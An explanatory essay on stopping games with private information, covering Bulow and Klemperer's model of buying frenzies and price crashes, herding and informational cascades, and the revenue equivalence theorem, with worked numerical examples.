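# Why People Stop at the Same Time: Frenzies, Crashes and Exit Waves in Games with Private Information

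## What a stopping game is and what counts as a cluster

A stopping game is a game in which each player chooses when to take one irreversible action, such as buying, investing, quitting or publishing a forecast. Economists use these games to explain why people often act in bunches, even when no outside news would account for it. Most of the explanations rely on private information, such as a valuation or a market report, that one player has and the others can only infer from behaviour.

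A seller with a few identical items lowers the price until somebody buys. Each buyer knows what an item is worth to her and wants to pay much less, but the stock may run out while she waits.

Several firms are halfway through building plants for the same market. Each has its own reports on future demand and can see whether the others are still building, but not what their reports contain. A firm that abandons its plant loses much of the money it has spent on it. Chip makers have faced such decisions, and *Investment, Private Information, and Social Learning* studies their suspensions of investment projects.

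Two analysts who have researched different parts of a company must each publish a forecast of its profit. Clients want the forecasts early, but whoever publishes second can see the other's forecast before settling on her own.

The buyers, the firms and the analysts each have one irreversible action, a free choice of when to take it, private information, and rivals or colleagues whose moves they can see. Without the other players, each would face an ordinary optimal stopping problem, the kind a lone firm solves when it decides how long to put up with falling profits. *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Exit Games with Singular Belief Dynamics* (2026) points out that even when a firm knows exactly at what point it will quit, its exit date looks random to a rival who does not know what quitting is worth to that firm.

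### Private values, common values and Bayes' rule

How much a player can learn from somebody else's move depends on what the private information is about. Under private values, each player's payoff depends on a personal valuation that is unrelated to what the item is worth to others. *Rational Frenzies and Crashes* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1994) uses the standard form, in which a buyer with valuation *v* who pays a price *p* gains *v* − *p*, and valuations are drawn independently from a distribution that everybody knows. A buyer who sees someone else buy learns that there is one fewer item and one fewer competitor, but learns nothing about what the item is worth to her.

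Under common values, the payoff depends on a fact that matters to everyone and about which each player holds a piece of evidence, usually called a signal. Bulow and Klemperer also work through a version of this kind, in which the item is worth the same to every buyer, namely the average of all their signals. There a purchase is good news about the item as well. The plants and the forecasts are common-value cases, and the falling price is, in its basic form, a private-value one. (Plenty of real markets mix the two. Someone buying a house cares about the garden and also about the resale price.)

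Observational learning means inferring what others know from what they do and from when they do it. In these models people do it by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to handle in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false)

Chamley's *Notes on Information and Coordination* (2020) gives the example of a hit-and-run accident in a town where 90 percent of the taxis are yellow and the rest are red. A witness from out of town, who gets the colour right four times in five, says that the taxi was red. The prior odds on red are 1 to 9. The witness is four times as likely to say "red" about a red taxi (0.8) as about a yellow one (0.2), so the odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13 or about 31 percent, and the taxi is still more likely to have been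 yellow. If a second, independent witness who was just as reliable also said "red", the odds would rise to 16 to 9, or 64 percent.

Players in a stopping game also learn from inaction. It is often most of the evidence they have, so their beliefs can change a lot while nothing visible happens. Suppose a firm with good news invests within the month half the time, and a firm with bad news never does. A month without an investment then halves the odds that the firm's news is good.

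### Why somebody has to move first

Waiting has a drawback in all these games. The buyer may lose the item, the firm keeps paying for a plant that the market may not need, and the analyst's forecast goes stale. Waiting also lets a player see what others do, which is useful only if they act.

An invented example shows the difficulty. A project returns 1 if demand is strong and loses 1 if it is weak. A firm thinks there is a 60 percent chance of strong demand, and a year's delay reduces any payoff by a tenth. Investing now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If all the other firms move this year and their choices reveal whether demand is strong, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, because the firm will then invest only if demand is strong. It therefore prefers to wait. If all the others wait, the firm learns nothing and waiting is worth only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so it prefers to invest now.

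Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, rule out the simplest candidates for a symmetric equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' and players with the same information behave the same way. If all the players with good news invested at once, their number would reveal the truth, and any one of them would gain by waiting briefly to see it. If they all planned to wait one period, any one of them would gain by investing immediately. The players' decisions therefore have to be spread out over time. In some models this happens because players randomise when they invest, and in others because they have different information, which leaves some with less to gain from waiting. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, built a theory of investment on this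 problem and found the equilibrium wasteful because delay reduces the players' payoffs.

Bulow and Klemperer's buyers face a version of the problem even though they have no common fact to learn about. The seller reoffers the remaining stock at the price of the first sale, so buyers have little reason to go first when going second costs the same. Yet they cannot all wait for the price to reach zero, since most of them would then wish they had bought a moment sooner. The first buyer moves for fear that there may be no stock left after someone else buys.

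When the players are trying to learn a common fact, the trade-off also limits how well the group can learn. Hauser, Murto and Välimäki (2023), in *Social Learning with Endogenous Timing*, reason that information must either arrive slowly or be poor, because if players expected a lot of it to come out quickly, they would all wait for it and none would come out.

### Clusters, herds and cascades

Decisions cluster when they fall close together in time, in content or in both, whatever the cause. Ten firms that cancel their plants in the same week cluster in time. Ten analysts who publish over three months, with forecasts within a cent of one another, cluster in content. A mechanism may produce one kind of clustering without the other. In the forecasting model in *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions* (Gul and Lundholm, 1995), forecasts resemble one another, but with more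 than two forecasters, only the last two also publish close together.

Gul and Lundholm also distinguished clustering from herding. They say that decisions cluster when they are very similar, and that people herd when this similarity arises because some of them ignore their own information entirely. A list of dates and forecasts is enough to establish clustering. Establishing herding also requires finding out what each person knew and showing that she would have done the same had she known something different, which is much harder to do from data. In Gul and Lundholm's own model, decisions cluster as if people were imitating each other, although everybody uses the available information efficiently.

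An informational cascade is a state in which no further action reveals private information, because everyone would act the same way whatever they privately knew. A small one arises in Chamley's taxi story if the visitor is replaced by a local who knows that only a tenth of the taxis are red and who reports whichever colour is likelier given both that fact and what he saw. If he thinks he saw red, the chance that the taxi was red is still only 31 percent, so he says "yellow". He would also say "yellow" if he thought he saw yellow, so the police learn nothing from him. A second local with equally good eyes who also thinks he saw red says "yellow" for the same reason. The two sightings together would have made red the likelier colour, but the police hear about neither.

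The literature uses its terms loosely, especially "herding". In the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a herd means that everyone behaves alike from some point on, which can happen on the right choice when all the evidence is public. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, reserve the word for behaviour that can lead a whole population into error. They note that if herding meant only correlated behaviour, it would cover investors who buy the same stock because the same news reached each of them separately.

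They also list causes of bunching that depend less on inference, or not at all. Depositors run on a bank because the last in line may get nothing. Fund managers copy one another because failing along with everyone else hurts their reputations less than failing alone. In such cases, one person's action directly changes another's payoff. Chamley and Gale exclude these effects by making a player's payoff depend only on her own action and the state of the world, so any bunching in their model must come from what players infer.

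### The queue models of 1992, and what free timing changes

In the best-known models of herding, nobody chooses when to act. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, have people choose in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier choices. In Banerjee's example, a hundred diners choose between two restaurants, and there is a 51 percent chance that restaurant A is better. Ninety-nine diners have signals in favour of B, but the one whose signal favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second diner infers her signal, which cancels out his own equally good signal for B, so he relies on the 51 percent and also goes to A. He would have gone there whatever his signal, so his choice reveals nothing about it. The third diner is therefore in the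 same position as the second, and all hundred end up at A. Bikhchandani and colleagues let people adopt or reject something that is equally likely to be good or bad. They find that even when signals are barely informative, the chance of no cascade after ten people is below 0.1 percent. When signals are right three times in four, about one cascade in five ends on the worse choice. Cascades are also fragile, because each contains the evidence of only the few people who chose before it began, so a small piece of public news can change the behaviour of thousands of people.

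A model in which people act one after another in a queue can explain why they make the same choice, but not why they act at the same time, because each person acts when her turn comes. Banerjee recognized this limitation. He called letting people choose when to act "a more natural assumption", and added that it would complicate matters immensely.

If players can choose when to act, the order in which they act reveals information. Bikhchandani and colleagues suspected in 1992 that the best-informed person would go first, having the least to gain from watching the others. A later model by Zhang, described in the 2021 survey, supports this. In it, everyone waits until the player with the most accurate signal acts, and then all the others follow at once. Their actions therefore cluster in both timing and content, based on one person's evidence.

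Free timing also changes why private information is wasted. In the queue models, the waste depends largely on how coarse the choice is. Someone who can only adopt or reject cannot show how confident she is, but if she could pick any point on a fine scale, later people could read her signal off her choice. Hauser and colleagues argue that with free timing, information is wasted for a more basic reason, because no player benefits from what her action teaches the others. They find two very different equilibria in the same game. In one, the players rush after the first mover and are often wrong. In the other, a large group almost surely ends up making the right choice, though possibly after a long delay. The freedom to wait can therefore prevent the errors of the queue models, but it does not always do so.

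### The three founding papers

Work on clustering in stopping games goes back to three papers from 1994 and 1995. *Collective Progress* (Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv, 2021) cites all three as forerunners of its study of exit waves, in which several players leave at once.

Bulow and Klemperer argued that buying rushes and sudden price falls can happen even when traders are rational and don't treat one another's purchases as news about quality. Buyers with quite different valuations may be willing to pay almost the same price at a given moment, so one sale can bring many of them in.

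Caplin and Leahy (1994), in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, studied the case of the half-built plants. They asked how an industry can carry on as normal when many of its firms already have bad news, and why the news then comes out all at once. They attributed both to routine behavior, which keeps firms' information private until some of them know enough to depart from the routine.

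In their forecasting paper, Faruk Gul and Russell Lundholm asked whether similar decisions are a sign that people have stopped using their own information. In their model, forecasts are similar because the forecaster who waits learns from the other's forecast, while the one who goes first has already learned something from the other's silence.

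## Why buyers with different valuations will pay almost the same price

### The rules of the sale

In Bulow and Klemperer's model, a seller has *K* identical units and *K* + *L* buyers each want one. Every valuation is an independent draw from the same distribution *F*, where *F*(*v*) is the probability that a valuation is at most *v*. The distribution is continuous, so the probability that two buyers have the same valuation is zero. Buyers are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average gain, and the only risk in waiting is that they may not get a unit.

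The seller starts at the highest possible valuation and lowers the price continuously until somebody buys. He then asks all remaining buyers, separately and at the same time, whether they want a unit at that price.

- If some accept and the stock covers them all, each gets a unit at that price. The seller then puts the same question to everybody who is left.
- If nobody accepts and units remain, the price starts falling again.
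- If more buyers accept than there are units, none of them gets one yet. The seller excludes everybody who declined, returns to the top price and starts again with those who accepted. Earlier sales stand.

The sale ends when the stock runs out.

The rule for excess demand calls for a restart, although most sellers would draw lots or serve whoever came first. Klemperer (2000), in *Why Every Economist Should Learn Some Auction Theory*, explains that a lottery could give a unit to one buyer while another with a higher valuation went without. The restart prevents this, and the model's solution depends on it.

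The offer to sell more units at the same price is closer to real practice, since American underwriters of new securities hold the initial price until the issue sells out or demand is plainly too weak. Smith (1996), in *Do Rational Traders Frenzy?*, objects that a fixed price poorly describes financial markets in general, where the price moves against people who rush in together.

### Valuation and willingness to pay

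In an example from Bulow and Klemperer, a personal computer is worth $15,000 to a shopper, but she won't pay more than $3,000 because she thinks that is roughly what computers cost. Her valuation, $15,000, is the most she would pay if this were her last chance to buy. Her willingness to pay, $3,000, is the most she will pay now, given that she can also buy later.

Suppose everybody knows that supply and demand balance at $3,000, and a seller asks $4,000. Nobody buys, because everybody knows that the price will have to come down. Every buyer with a valuation above $3,000 is willing to pay at most $3,000, and the others will pay up to their valuations. A graph of what each buyer will pay, ordered from the highest valuation to the lowest, is flat at first and then follows the demand curve.

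When valuations are private, nobody knows what the final price will be, so each buyer has to estimate it while the stock may be running out. The direct way to find her best strategy is to work out what she should do after every possible history of prices and sales, given that all the others are doing the same. Klemperer (1999) calls this "intractably hard" in *Auction Theory*, his survey of the field. He and Bulow avoided this calculation by using a theorem about auctions.

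### The revenue equivalence theorem

Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, give an example with one item and two bidders, whose valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder drops out. Each bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches her valuation, so the winner pays the loser's valuation. A bidder with a valuation of 80 wins with probability 0.8 and pays 40 on average when she wins, because the loser's valuation is then equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays her own bid, each bidder bids half her valuation in equilibrium. The bidder with a valuation of 80 therefore bids 40 and again wins with probability 0.8, so her expected payment is 32 in both auctions.

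William Vickrey found cases of this kind in 1961. Twenty years later Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, and, independently, Riley and Samuelson showed how general the result is. For *k* identical units it goes as follows. Take risk-neutral buyers who want one unit each and whose private valuations are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Consider any selling procedure which, in equilibrium,

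1. always gives the units to the *k* buyers with the highest valuations, and
2. leaves a buyer with the lowest possible valuation an expected gain of zero.

All such procedures bring the seller the same expected revenue, and a buyer with a given valuation pays the same amount on average in each.

The proof, which follows the version in Klemperer's survey, rests on the fact that any buyer could behave as if her valuation were different.

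**Step 1.** Pick any procedure that meets the two conditions. Let *P*(*v*) be the probability that a buyer with valuation *v* gets a unit, and let *S*(*v*) be her expected gain, or surplus. Then

*S*(*v*) = *v* × *P*(*v*) − her expected payment.

**Step 2.** Suppose she does exactly what a buyer with valuation *w* would do. She then wins as often as that buyer and pays as much, but each unit she wins is worth *v* − *w* more to her. Her expected gain is *S*(*w*) + (*v* − *w*) × *P*(*w*). In equilibrium this can't be better than following her own strategy, so

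*S*(*v*) ≥ *S*(*w*) + (*v* − *w*) × *P*(*w*).

In the sealed-bid example, the bidder with a valuation of 80 has an expected gain of 0.8 × (80 − 40) = 32. If she behaved like someone with a valuation of 70, she would bid 35 and win with probability 0.7, for an expected gain of 0.7 × (80 − 35) = 31.5.

**Step 3.** Now take two buyers whose valuations, *v* and *v* + *d*, are very close. Neither gains by imitating the other. Writing out the inequality from step 2 once for each of them and rearranging gives

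*P*(*v*) ≤ [*S*(*v* + *d*) − *S*(*v*)] ÷ *d* ≤ *P*(*v* + *d*).

As *d* shrinks to zero, the two outer terms converge, so the surplus rises with the valuation at the rate *P*(*v*). Intuitively, an extra dollar of valuation is worth a dollar to a buyer only when she gets a unit.

**Step 4.** *S*(*v*) therefore equals the surplus of a buyer with the lowest possible valuation, plus the area under the graph of *P* from that valuation to *v*. By condition 2, the lowest-valuation buyer's surplus is zero. By condition 1, *P*(*v*) is the probability that fewer than *k* of the other buyers have valuations above *v*, which depends only on the distribution and the numbers of buyers and units. So *S*(*v*) is the same in every procedure that meets the conditions.

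**Step 5.** By step 1, the expected payment is *v* × *P*(*v*) − *S*(*v*), so it is also the same. The sum of these expected payments over all buyers is the seller's expected revenue.

In the two-bidder example, *P*(*v*) = *v*/100. The area under this line up to 80 is a triangle with base 80 and height 0.8, so the surplus is 32. The expected payment is then 80 × 0.8 − 32 = 32, as before, but this calculation doesn't require working out a bidding strategy.

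### The price at which each buyer comes forward

The theorem applies to the falling-price sale if the units go to the buyers with the highest valuations, and Bulow and Klemperer argue that they do. At any price, a buyer is more likely to get a unit if she offers to buy than if she holds back, and that extra chance is worth more to someone with a higher valuation. So if one buyer gains by making an offer, every buyer with a higher valuation does too. As Smith describes the trade-off, the higher a buyer's valuation, the less a further price cut matters to her compared with the risk of losing the unit. A buyer with the lowest possible valuation never gets a unit and never pays anything, so the second condition also holds.

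As the sale goes on, the buyers learn only that the remaining valuations lie within some range. At any moment, the rest of the sale is therefore a smaller sale of the same kind, so the theorem applies to it too.

Let *k* be the number of units left and *k* + *l* the number of buyers left. Suppose the seller stopped and sold the remaining units in an ascending auction. The price would rise until only *k* buyers were still in. Each of them would pay the valuation of the last person to drop out, which is the (*k* + 1)st highest. A buyer with valuation *v* who won a unit would therefore expect to pay

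*ω*(*v*) = the expected (*k* + 1)st highest of the *k* + *l* remaining valuations, given that it is below *v*.

By the theorem, this is also what she expects to pay in the falling-price sale if she gets a unit.

To turn this into a rule about when to buy, Bulow and Klemperer look at the marginal buyer, who is indifferent between accepting the current price *p* and holding back. If she accepts and there is enough stock, she pays *p*. If there is too little stock, she gets nothing, because she has the lowest valuation of all those who accepted and the others will outbid her after the restart. Her expected payment, given that she gets a unit, is therefore *p*, and by the theorem it also equals *ω*(*v*), where *v* is her valuation. Since *ω*(*v*) rises with *v*, buyers with higher valuations accept and buyers with lower valuations don't. This gives the paper's central proposition, that at any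 point in the sale a buyer with valuation *v* is willing to pay up to *ω*(*v*) and so offers to buy exactly when *ω*(*v*) ≥ *p*.

A buyer above the margin can accept a price of *p* while expecting to pay more than *p* on average. If too many people accept, the sale restarts, and the price can be higher the second time.

The argument assumes very little about how the seller will set later prices. Bulow and Klemperer extend it to any procedure in which he calls out prices, sells to everyone who accepts when he can, and otherwise asks them to pay more. This partly answers Smith's objection. In the private-value model, willingness to pay is the same whether or not the seller holds the price after a sale, although the number of people who can buy at that price may be quite different.

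### Why the curve is flat at the top

In an example with 20 buyers and 10 units, valuations are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The calculation uses the average value of the *j*th highest of *n* such draws, which is (*n* + 1 − *j*) ÷ (*n* + 1).

A buyer with a valuation of 1 knows that the other 19 buyers all have lower valuations. The 11th highest valuation overall is therefore the 10th highest of those 19, which averages (19 + 1 − 10) ÷ (19 + 1) = 0.5, so she will pay 0.5.

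A buyer with a valuation of 0.8 makes a different estimate from the top buyer only because she has to assume that the 11th highest valuation is below 0.8. This assumption fails only if at least ten of the other 19 buyers have valuations above 0.8, and on average fewer than four do. Bulow and Klemperer put the probability that it holds at 0.998, so it barely changes her estimate. She is willing to pay 0.499, only 0.001 less than the top buyer, whose valuation is 0.2 higher.

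Working out *ω* for other valuations in the same example gives the rest of the curve:

| Valuation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay at the start | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.492 | 0.464 | 0.412 | 0.343 | 0.263 |

A buyer with a valuation of 0.3 gets a unit only if demand is extremely weak, so assuming that she wins changes her estimate of the price a lot. Her willingness to pay is not far below her valuation. Buyers with the highest valuations, by contrast, are nearly certain to get one of the ten units. They are all estimating the same thing, the price at which demand equals ten units, and they have almost the same information about it. A higher valuation increases a buyer's gain from buying but hardly affects how much she needs to pay.

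The curve is this flat only because there are several units. With one unit and 20 buyers, a buyer would have to beat all 19 others, and she would pay the average of the highest of 19 draws below her own valuation *v*, which is 0.95*v*. A buyer with a valuation of 1 would then pay 0.95, and one with a valuation of 0.8 would pay only 0.76. With two or more units, the curve is exactly level at the highest possible valuation, whatever the slope of the demand curve. A slightly lower valuation changes the estimate only if at least *k* other buyers have valuations in the small gap between the two, and when *k* is 2 or more, the probability of this shrinks faster than the gap does.

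An ordinary demand curve shows how many people would accept a final price. If valuations run from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, a final price of 50 attracts ten of the 20 buyers on average, and lowering it to 49.99 adds 0.002 of a buyer. In Bulow and Klemperer's sale, only a buyer with a valuation of exactly 100 would accept an opening price of 50, and the chance that there is one is zero. They calculate that if the seller then drops the price straight to 49.99, 3¼ buyers will accept on average, because everybody with a valuation above about 84 is willing to pay that much.

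When the price falls continuously, the buyers revise their estimates on the way down. With valuations between 0 and 1 again, a buyer with a valuation of 0.8 still waits when the price reaches 0.499. The price has passed 0.5 without a sale, so she knows that nobody has a valuation close to 1, and she now expects the units to go for a little less. While nobody buys, the asking price is always half of the highest valuation still possible. The first sale therefore takes place at half of the highest actual valuation, or 0.476 on average. For valuations spread uniformly between any two limits *a* and *b*, a buyer at the top of the range will pay (*ka* + *lb*) ÷ (*k* + *l*).

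All this time, the other buyers with high valuations are only just unwilling to buy. If the price has fallen to 0.45, the most that the buyer with a valuation of 0.8 will pay is less than 0.0001 below that price. This is why one sale can bring in many buyers.

### Why the procedure suits the seller

By the revenue equivalence theorem, the falling-price sale raises as much on average as any standard auction that gives the units to the same people. In the example with 20 buyers, the units sell for an average of 10/21, or about 0.476, which is the expected 11th highest valuation.

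Whether some other procedure could do better depends on the distribution of valuations. Bulow and Klemperer's seller can't, as long as he has to sell all *K* units and the distribution is "regular". Myerson introduced this condition, which requires that

*v* − [1 − *F*(*v*)] ÷ *f*(*v*)

always increases with *v*, where *f* is the density of the distribution, roughly how common valuations near *v* are. Bulow and Roberts showed that this expression is a monopolist's marginal revenue. Suppose a seller offers one buyer a unit at a price of *v*. She accepts with probability 1 − *F*(*v*), which plays the part of the quantity sold. To make a sale slightly more likely, he has to lower the price slightly. He then gains *v* on each extra sale but loses a little on all the sales he would have made anyway, and the expression is the difference between the two.

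They also showed that if a procedure leaves no surplus to a buyer with the lowest possible valuation, its expected revenue equals the expected sum of the winners' marginal revenues. A seller who has to sell *K* units therefore does best by selling them to the *K* buyers with the highest marginal revenues. If the distribution is regular, these are the buyers with the highest valuations, who get the units in the falling-price sale. For valuations uniform between 0 and 1, marginal revenue is 2*v* − 1, which increases with *v*. The ten highest of 20 valuations average 0.738, so their marginal revenues average 0.476, the same revenue per unit as before. Regularity also holds for the rest of the sale at every stage, so the seller never has a reason to switch to another procedure partway through.

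If the seller is allowed to keep some units, he can earn more by setting a reserve price, below which he refuses to sell. Myerson gives the example of a single buyer with a valuation between 0 and 100. If the seller always let her have the item, she would claim to value it at almost nothing. If he refuses to take less than 50, he earns 25 on average, although half the time he keeps an item he has no use for. In Bulow and Klemperer's model, a reserve price *r* changes the willingness to pay to the expected value of the larger of *r* and the (*k* + 1)st highest valuation.

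Uniform, normal and exponential distributions are all regular, but a distribution with two separate peaks may not be. In Bulow and Roberts's example of an irregular case, the demand curve bends so that marginal revenue jumps from 20 to 50 at the 20th buyer. A seller with 20 units could charge everybody the market-clearing price of 60 and earn 1,200. He could instead offer a guaranteed unit for 65, which 15 buyers accept, and hold a lottery among the next 15 for the right to buy one of the last five units at 55. This earns him 15 × 65 + 5 × 55 = 1,250. A buyer who values a unit at 70 is indifferent between the two offers, because she gains 5 from the guaranteed unit and an average of 5 from a one-in-three chance of paying 55. Loertscher and Muir (2022), in *Monopoly Pricing, Optimal Randomization, and Resale*, use this kind of irregularity to explain why real sellers sometimes underprice their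 goods and ration them. In such cases, Bulow and Klemperer's seller would also gain from committing in advance to sudden price cuts followed by lotteries.

The case for the falling price also depends on buyers being risk-neutral. A risk-averse buyer will pay extra to avoid losing the unit, so auctions that would otherwise earn the same revenue no longer do. In *A Dynamic Theory of Random Price Discounts*, Dilmé and Garrett (2025) study risk-averse buyers who arrive over time and choose when to buy. The seller does best by keeping the price high and constant most of the time, with occasional runs of discounts that start at random moments.

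## How one sale sets off a buying frenzy and a frenzy ends in a price crash

In the falling-price sale, the buyer with the highest valuation, *v*1, buys the first unit, and the others can work out her valuation from the price she pays. Before she bought, they knew only that each rival's valuation lay somewhere in the remaining range. Now they know that one rival was at the top of it, so competition is a little stronger than they expected. Each of them therefore expects to pay slightly more for one of the remaining units. The seller is still offering those units at the old price, so everyone whose willingness to pay has risen above it accepts.

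Bulow and Klemperer define a frenzy as several sales at a single price. A crash occurs if, after a sale, everybody knows that nobody will buy again until the price has fallen by a definite amount.

### The sale step by step

1. The seller lowers the price until the buyer with the highest remaining valuation buys. She pays exactly what she is willing to pay at that moment.
2. There is now one unit fewer and one buyer fewer, and every remaining buyer's willingness to pay goes up.
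3. The seller offers the remaining *k* units at the same price. For some cutoff valuation *c*, willingness to pay now equals the price, and everybody with a valuation of at least *c* accepts.
4. The next step depends on how many buyers accept.
   - If fewer than *k* accept, each of them gets a unit. The others now know that all the remaining valuations are below *c*, and they revise their willingness to pay. If a buyer with a valuation just below *c* would now pay more than the current price, the seller returns to step 3 and the frenzy continues with a lower cutoff. If she would pay less, the price crashes to the amount she would pay, and the seller returns to step 1.
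   - If exactly *k* accept, the sale is over.
   - If more than *k* accept, the sale restarts among them, and everybody knows that their valuations are at least *c*.

When fewer than *k* buyers accept, the remaining buyers' willingness to pay changes for two reasons. It rises because fewer units are left, and it falls because nobody left has a valuation above *c*. The second effect is the same however many accept, because the cutoff is fixed before anybody answers, while the first grows with each acceptance. Many acceptances therefore help the seller, because the remaining buyers have to compete for very few units. If only a few accept, the seller still has most of the stock and no high-valuation buyers left to sell it to.

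With at least two units on offer, either result is possible. If all but one of the units sell, there is always another round, and if nobody accepts, there is always a crash. When only one unit is on offer and nobody accepts it, the price starts falling again from where it was.

### Five buyers and three units

Suppose five buyers compete for three units, and their valuations are uniformly distributed between 0 and some upper limit. By the formula for uniform valuations, the first sale takes place at a price of 0.4*v*₁. Four buyers and two units remain, and each remaining buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *v*₁.

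A buyer whose valuation is a fraction *x* of *v*1 gets one of the two units if at most one of the other three buyers has a higher valuation. She then expects to pay the third highest of the four valuations. All amounts below are fractions of *v*1.

- With probability *x*³, nobody is above her. The third highest valuation is then the middle one of the other three, which averages *x*/2.
- With probability 3*x*²(1 − *x*), one buyer is above her. The third highest valuation is then the higher of the two below her, which averages 2*x*/3.

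Weighting the two amounts by their probabilities gives a willingness to pay of

(2*x* − 1.5*x*²) ÷ (3 − 2*x*).

For a buyer at the top (*x* = 1) this is 0.5, up from 0.4 before the sale. It equals the current price of 0.4 at *x* = 2/3, so every buyer with a valuation above two thirds of *v*1 accepts. Each of the four buyers has a 1/3 chance of being in that group.

| Buyers who accept | Probability | What follows |
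|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | The price crashes from 0.40 to 0.33 |
| One | 39.5% | One unit is left, and the seller offers it at 0.40 again |
| Two | 29.6% | The sale is over, with all three units sold at 0.40 |
| Three or four | 11.1% | They compete again, and neither unit sells for less than 0.67 |

If nobody accepts, the price immediately falls by a sixth. It then falls continuously until it reaches half the highest remaining valuation, or 0.27 on average, when the next buyer comes forward. By then the price is a third lower than at the first sale.

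If one buyer accepts, the news is good enough to keep the frenzy going. Each of the three remaining buyers is willing to pay two thirds of her valuation for the last unit, so any of them with a valuation above 0.6 now accepts. Bulow and Klemperer calculate a 27 percent chance that at least one does, and a chance of over 90 percent that a frenzy occurs at some point in this small sale.

### Twenty buyers and ten units

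Larger sales have larger frenzies. With 20 buyers and 10 units, the first unit sells at 0.5*v*1. A buyer at the top of the remaining range would then pay up to 0.526, and one with a valuation of 0.8 would pay up to 0.525, so the curve has moved up but is as flat as before. Every buyer with a valuation above about 0.65 is now willing to pay more than 0.5. On average, 6.6 of the remaining 19 buyers join the first round. The standard deviation is about two, so it's quite possible that only three or four join.

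The formula for uniform valuations gives the most that anybody would pay after the first round, again as a fraction of *v*1:

| Buyers who join | Units left | Highest willingness to pay afterwards | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.35 | Crash of 31% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.41 | Crash of 18% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.47 | Crash of 6% |
| 6 | 3 | Just over 0.50 | Second round |
| 8 | 1 | 0.60 | Second round |
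| 9 | 0 | – | The sale is over |
| 10 or more | 9 | – | Those who joined compete again |

The frenzy continues even though six buyers are slightly fewer than the seller expected. After the first sale, the price equals what the seller expects to get for each remaining unit. But the next purchase depends on the most eager buyer left, who knows that her own valuation is high and so expects a higher price than the seller does. A slightly lower number of buyers than expected isn't enough to deter her. Bulow and Klemperer say a frenzy continues if the news is good for the seller, or "bad but not awful".

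Each new round of a frenzy has a lower cutoff, which brings in people with lower valuations. The more buyers joined the last round, the further the cutoff falls.

Surprises even out only slowly as the number of buyers grows. With 100 buyers and 50 units, 40 buyers join the first round on average. The chance that the price falls by more than 10 percent once buying stops at the first price is still greater than one in ten, and the chance that it falls by more than 15 percent is above 2 percent.

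### Why anybody buys first

Buying second costs no more than buying first, so a buyer goes first only for fear that the stock will run out. Bulow and Klemperer use this to show, without any calculation, that frenzies must be large. For anyone to go first, there must be a substantial risk that the first purchase immediately brings more offers than there are units, and that risk is substantial only if the expected number of simultaneous offers is large.

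We can use the five-buyer example to check that the risk is just big enough. Suppose the buyer with the highest valuation, *v*1, lets the price fall past 0.4*v*1 and waits for the buyer with the second highest valuation, *v*2, to buy at 0.4*v*2. She then accepts at the same price. Two units are left, and each of the three other buyers also accepts with probability 1/3.

- With probability 20/27, at most one of the three accepts, and she gets her unit for 0.4*v*2.
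- With probability 6/27, two of them accept. Three people then compete for two units, and she ends up paying 7/9 of *v*2.
- With probability 1/27, all three accept, and she pays 5/6 of *v*2.

Her average payment is exactly 0.5*v*2. Since *v*2 averages 0.8*v*1, waiting costs her 0.4*v*1 on average, the same as buying first. About three times in four she gets a bargain by waiting, but otherwise she pays roughly twice as much as the buyer before her.

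### How higher valuations can lower the seller's revenue

In the falling-price sale, the seller can lose when a buyer's valuation goes up, which never happens in an ascending auction. Bulow and Klemperer give two lists of valuations for five buyers and three units, with an upper limit of 1.

In the first list, the valuations are 0.95, 0.62, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.40. The first unit sells for 0.38. The cutoff for joining is two thirds of 0.95, or 0.633, and the second buyer's valuation of 0.62 is just below it. The price crashes and then falls further, until the second buyer buys at 0.31. The third buyer also buys at that price, and the seller's total revenue is 1.00.

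In the second list, every buyer has a lower valuation: 0.90, 0.61, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. The first unit sells for 0.36, which puts the cutoff at 0.60, and this time the second buyer's valuation is just above it. Her purchase lowers the cutoff to 0.54, so the third buyer buys too. All three units sell for 0.36, for a revenue of 1.08.

In the first list, the buyer with the highest valuation paid a little more for her own unit, which made the price slightly too high for the next person. An ascending auction would have earned 1.35 from the first list and only 0.90 from the second, because all three winners would pay the fourth highest valuation. The revenue equivalence theorem applies only to averages over all possible valuations, so it allows differences this large in a particular sale. Two sales that look almost the same from outside can end very differently. In the working-paper version of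 their article, Bulow and Klemperer stress that a small increase in one buyer's valuation can move the average price a long way up or down, even though that valuation carries little information about overall demand.

### Lotteries, resale, common values and elastic supply

Frenzies get larger if the seller responds to excess demand by drawing lots instead of restarting the sale. The marginal buyer, who would get nothing after a restart, may now get a unit at the current price, so buyers with somewhat lower valuations also accept. In the five-buyer example, an average of 47 percent of the remaining buyers join after the first sale, compared with 33 percent under the original rule, and larger crashes become possible.

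The revenue equivalence theorem doesn't cover lotteries, but Bulow and Klemperer can still handle them when valuations are uniform between 0 and 1. The surplus of a top buyer, whose valuation is 1, is the area under the graph of each valuation's chance of getting a unit. In the uniform case, that area is also the average buyer's chance of getting a unit, which is 0.6 with three units among five buyers, however the seller rations them. The top buyer therefore gains 0.6 and still comes forward at a price of 0.4, and the rationing method changes only how many people follow her.

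Resale should increase the number further. A buyer who wins a unit in a lottery might resell it to someone who values it more, so she is willing to pay more for it.

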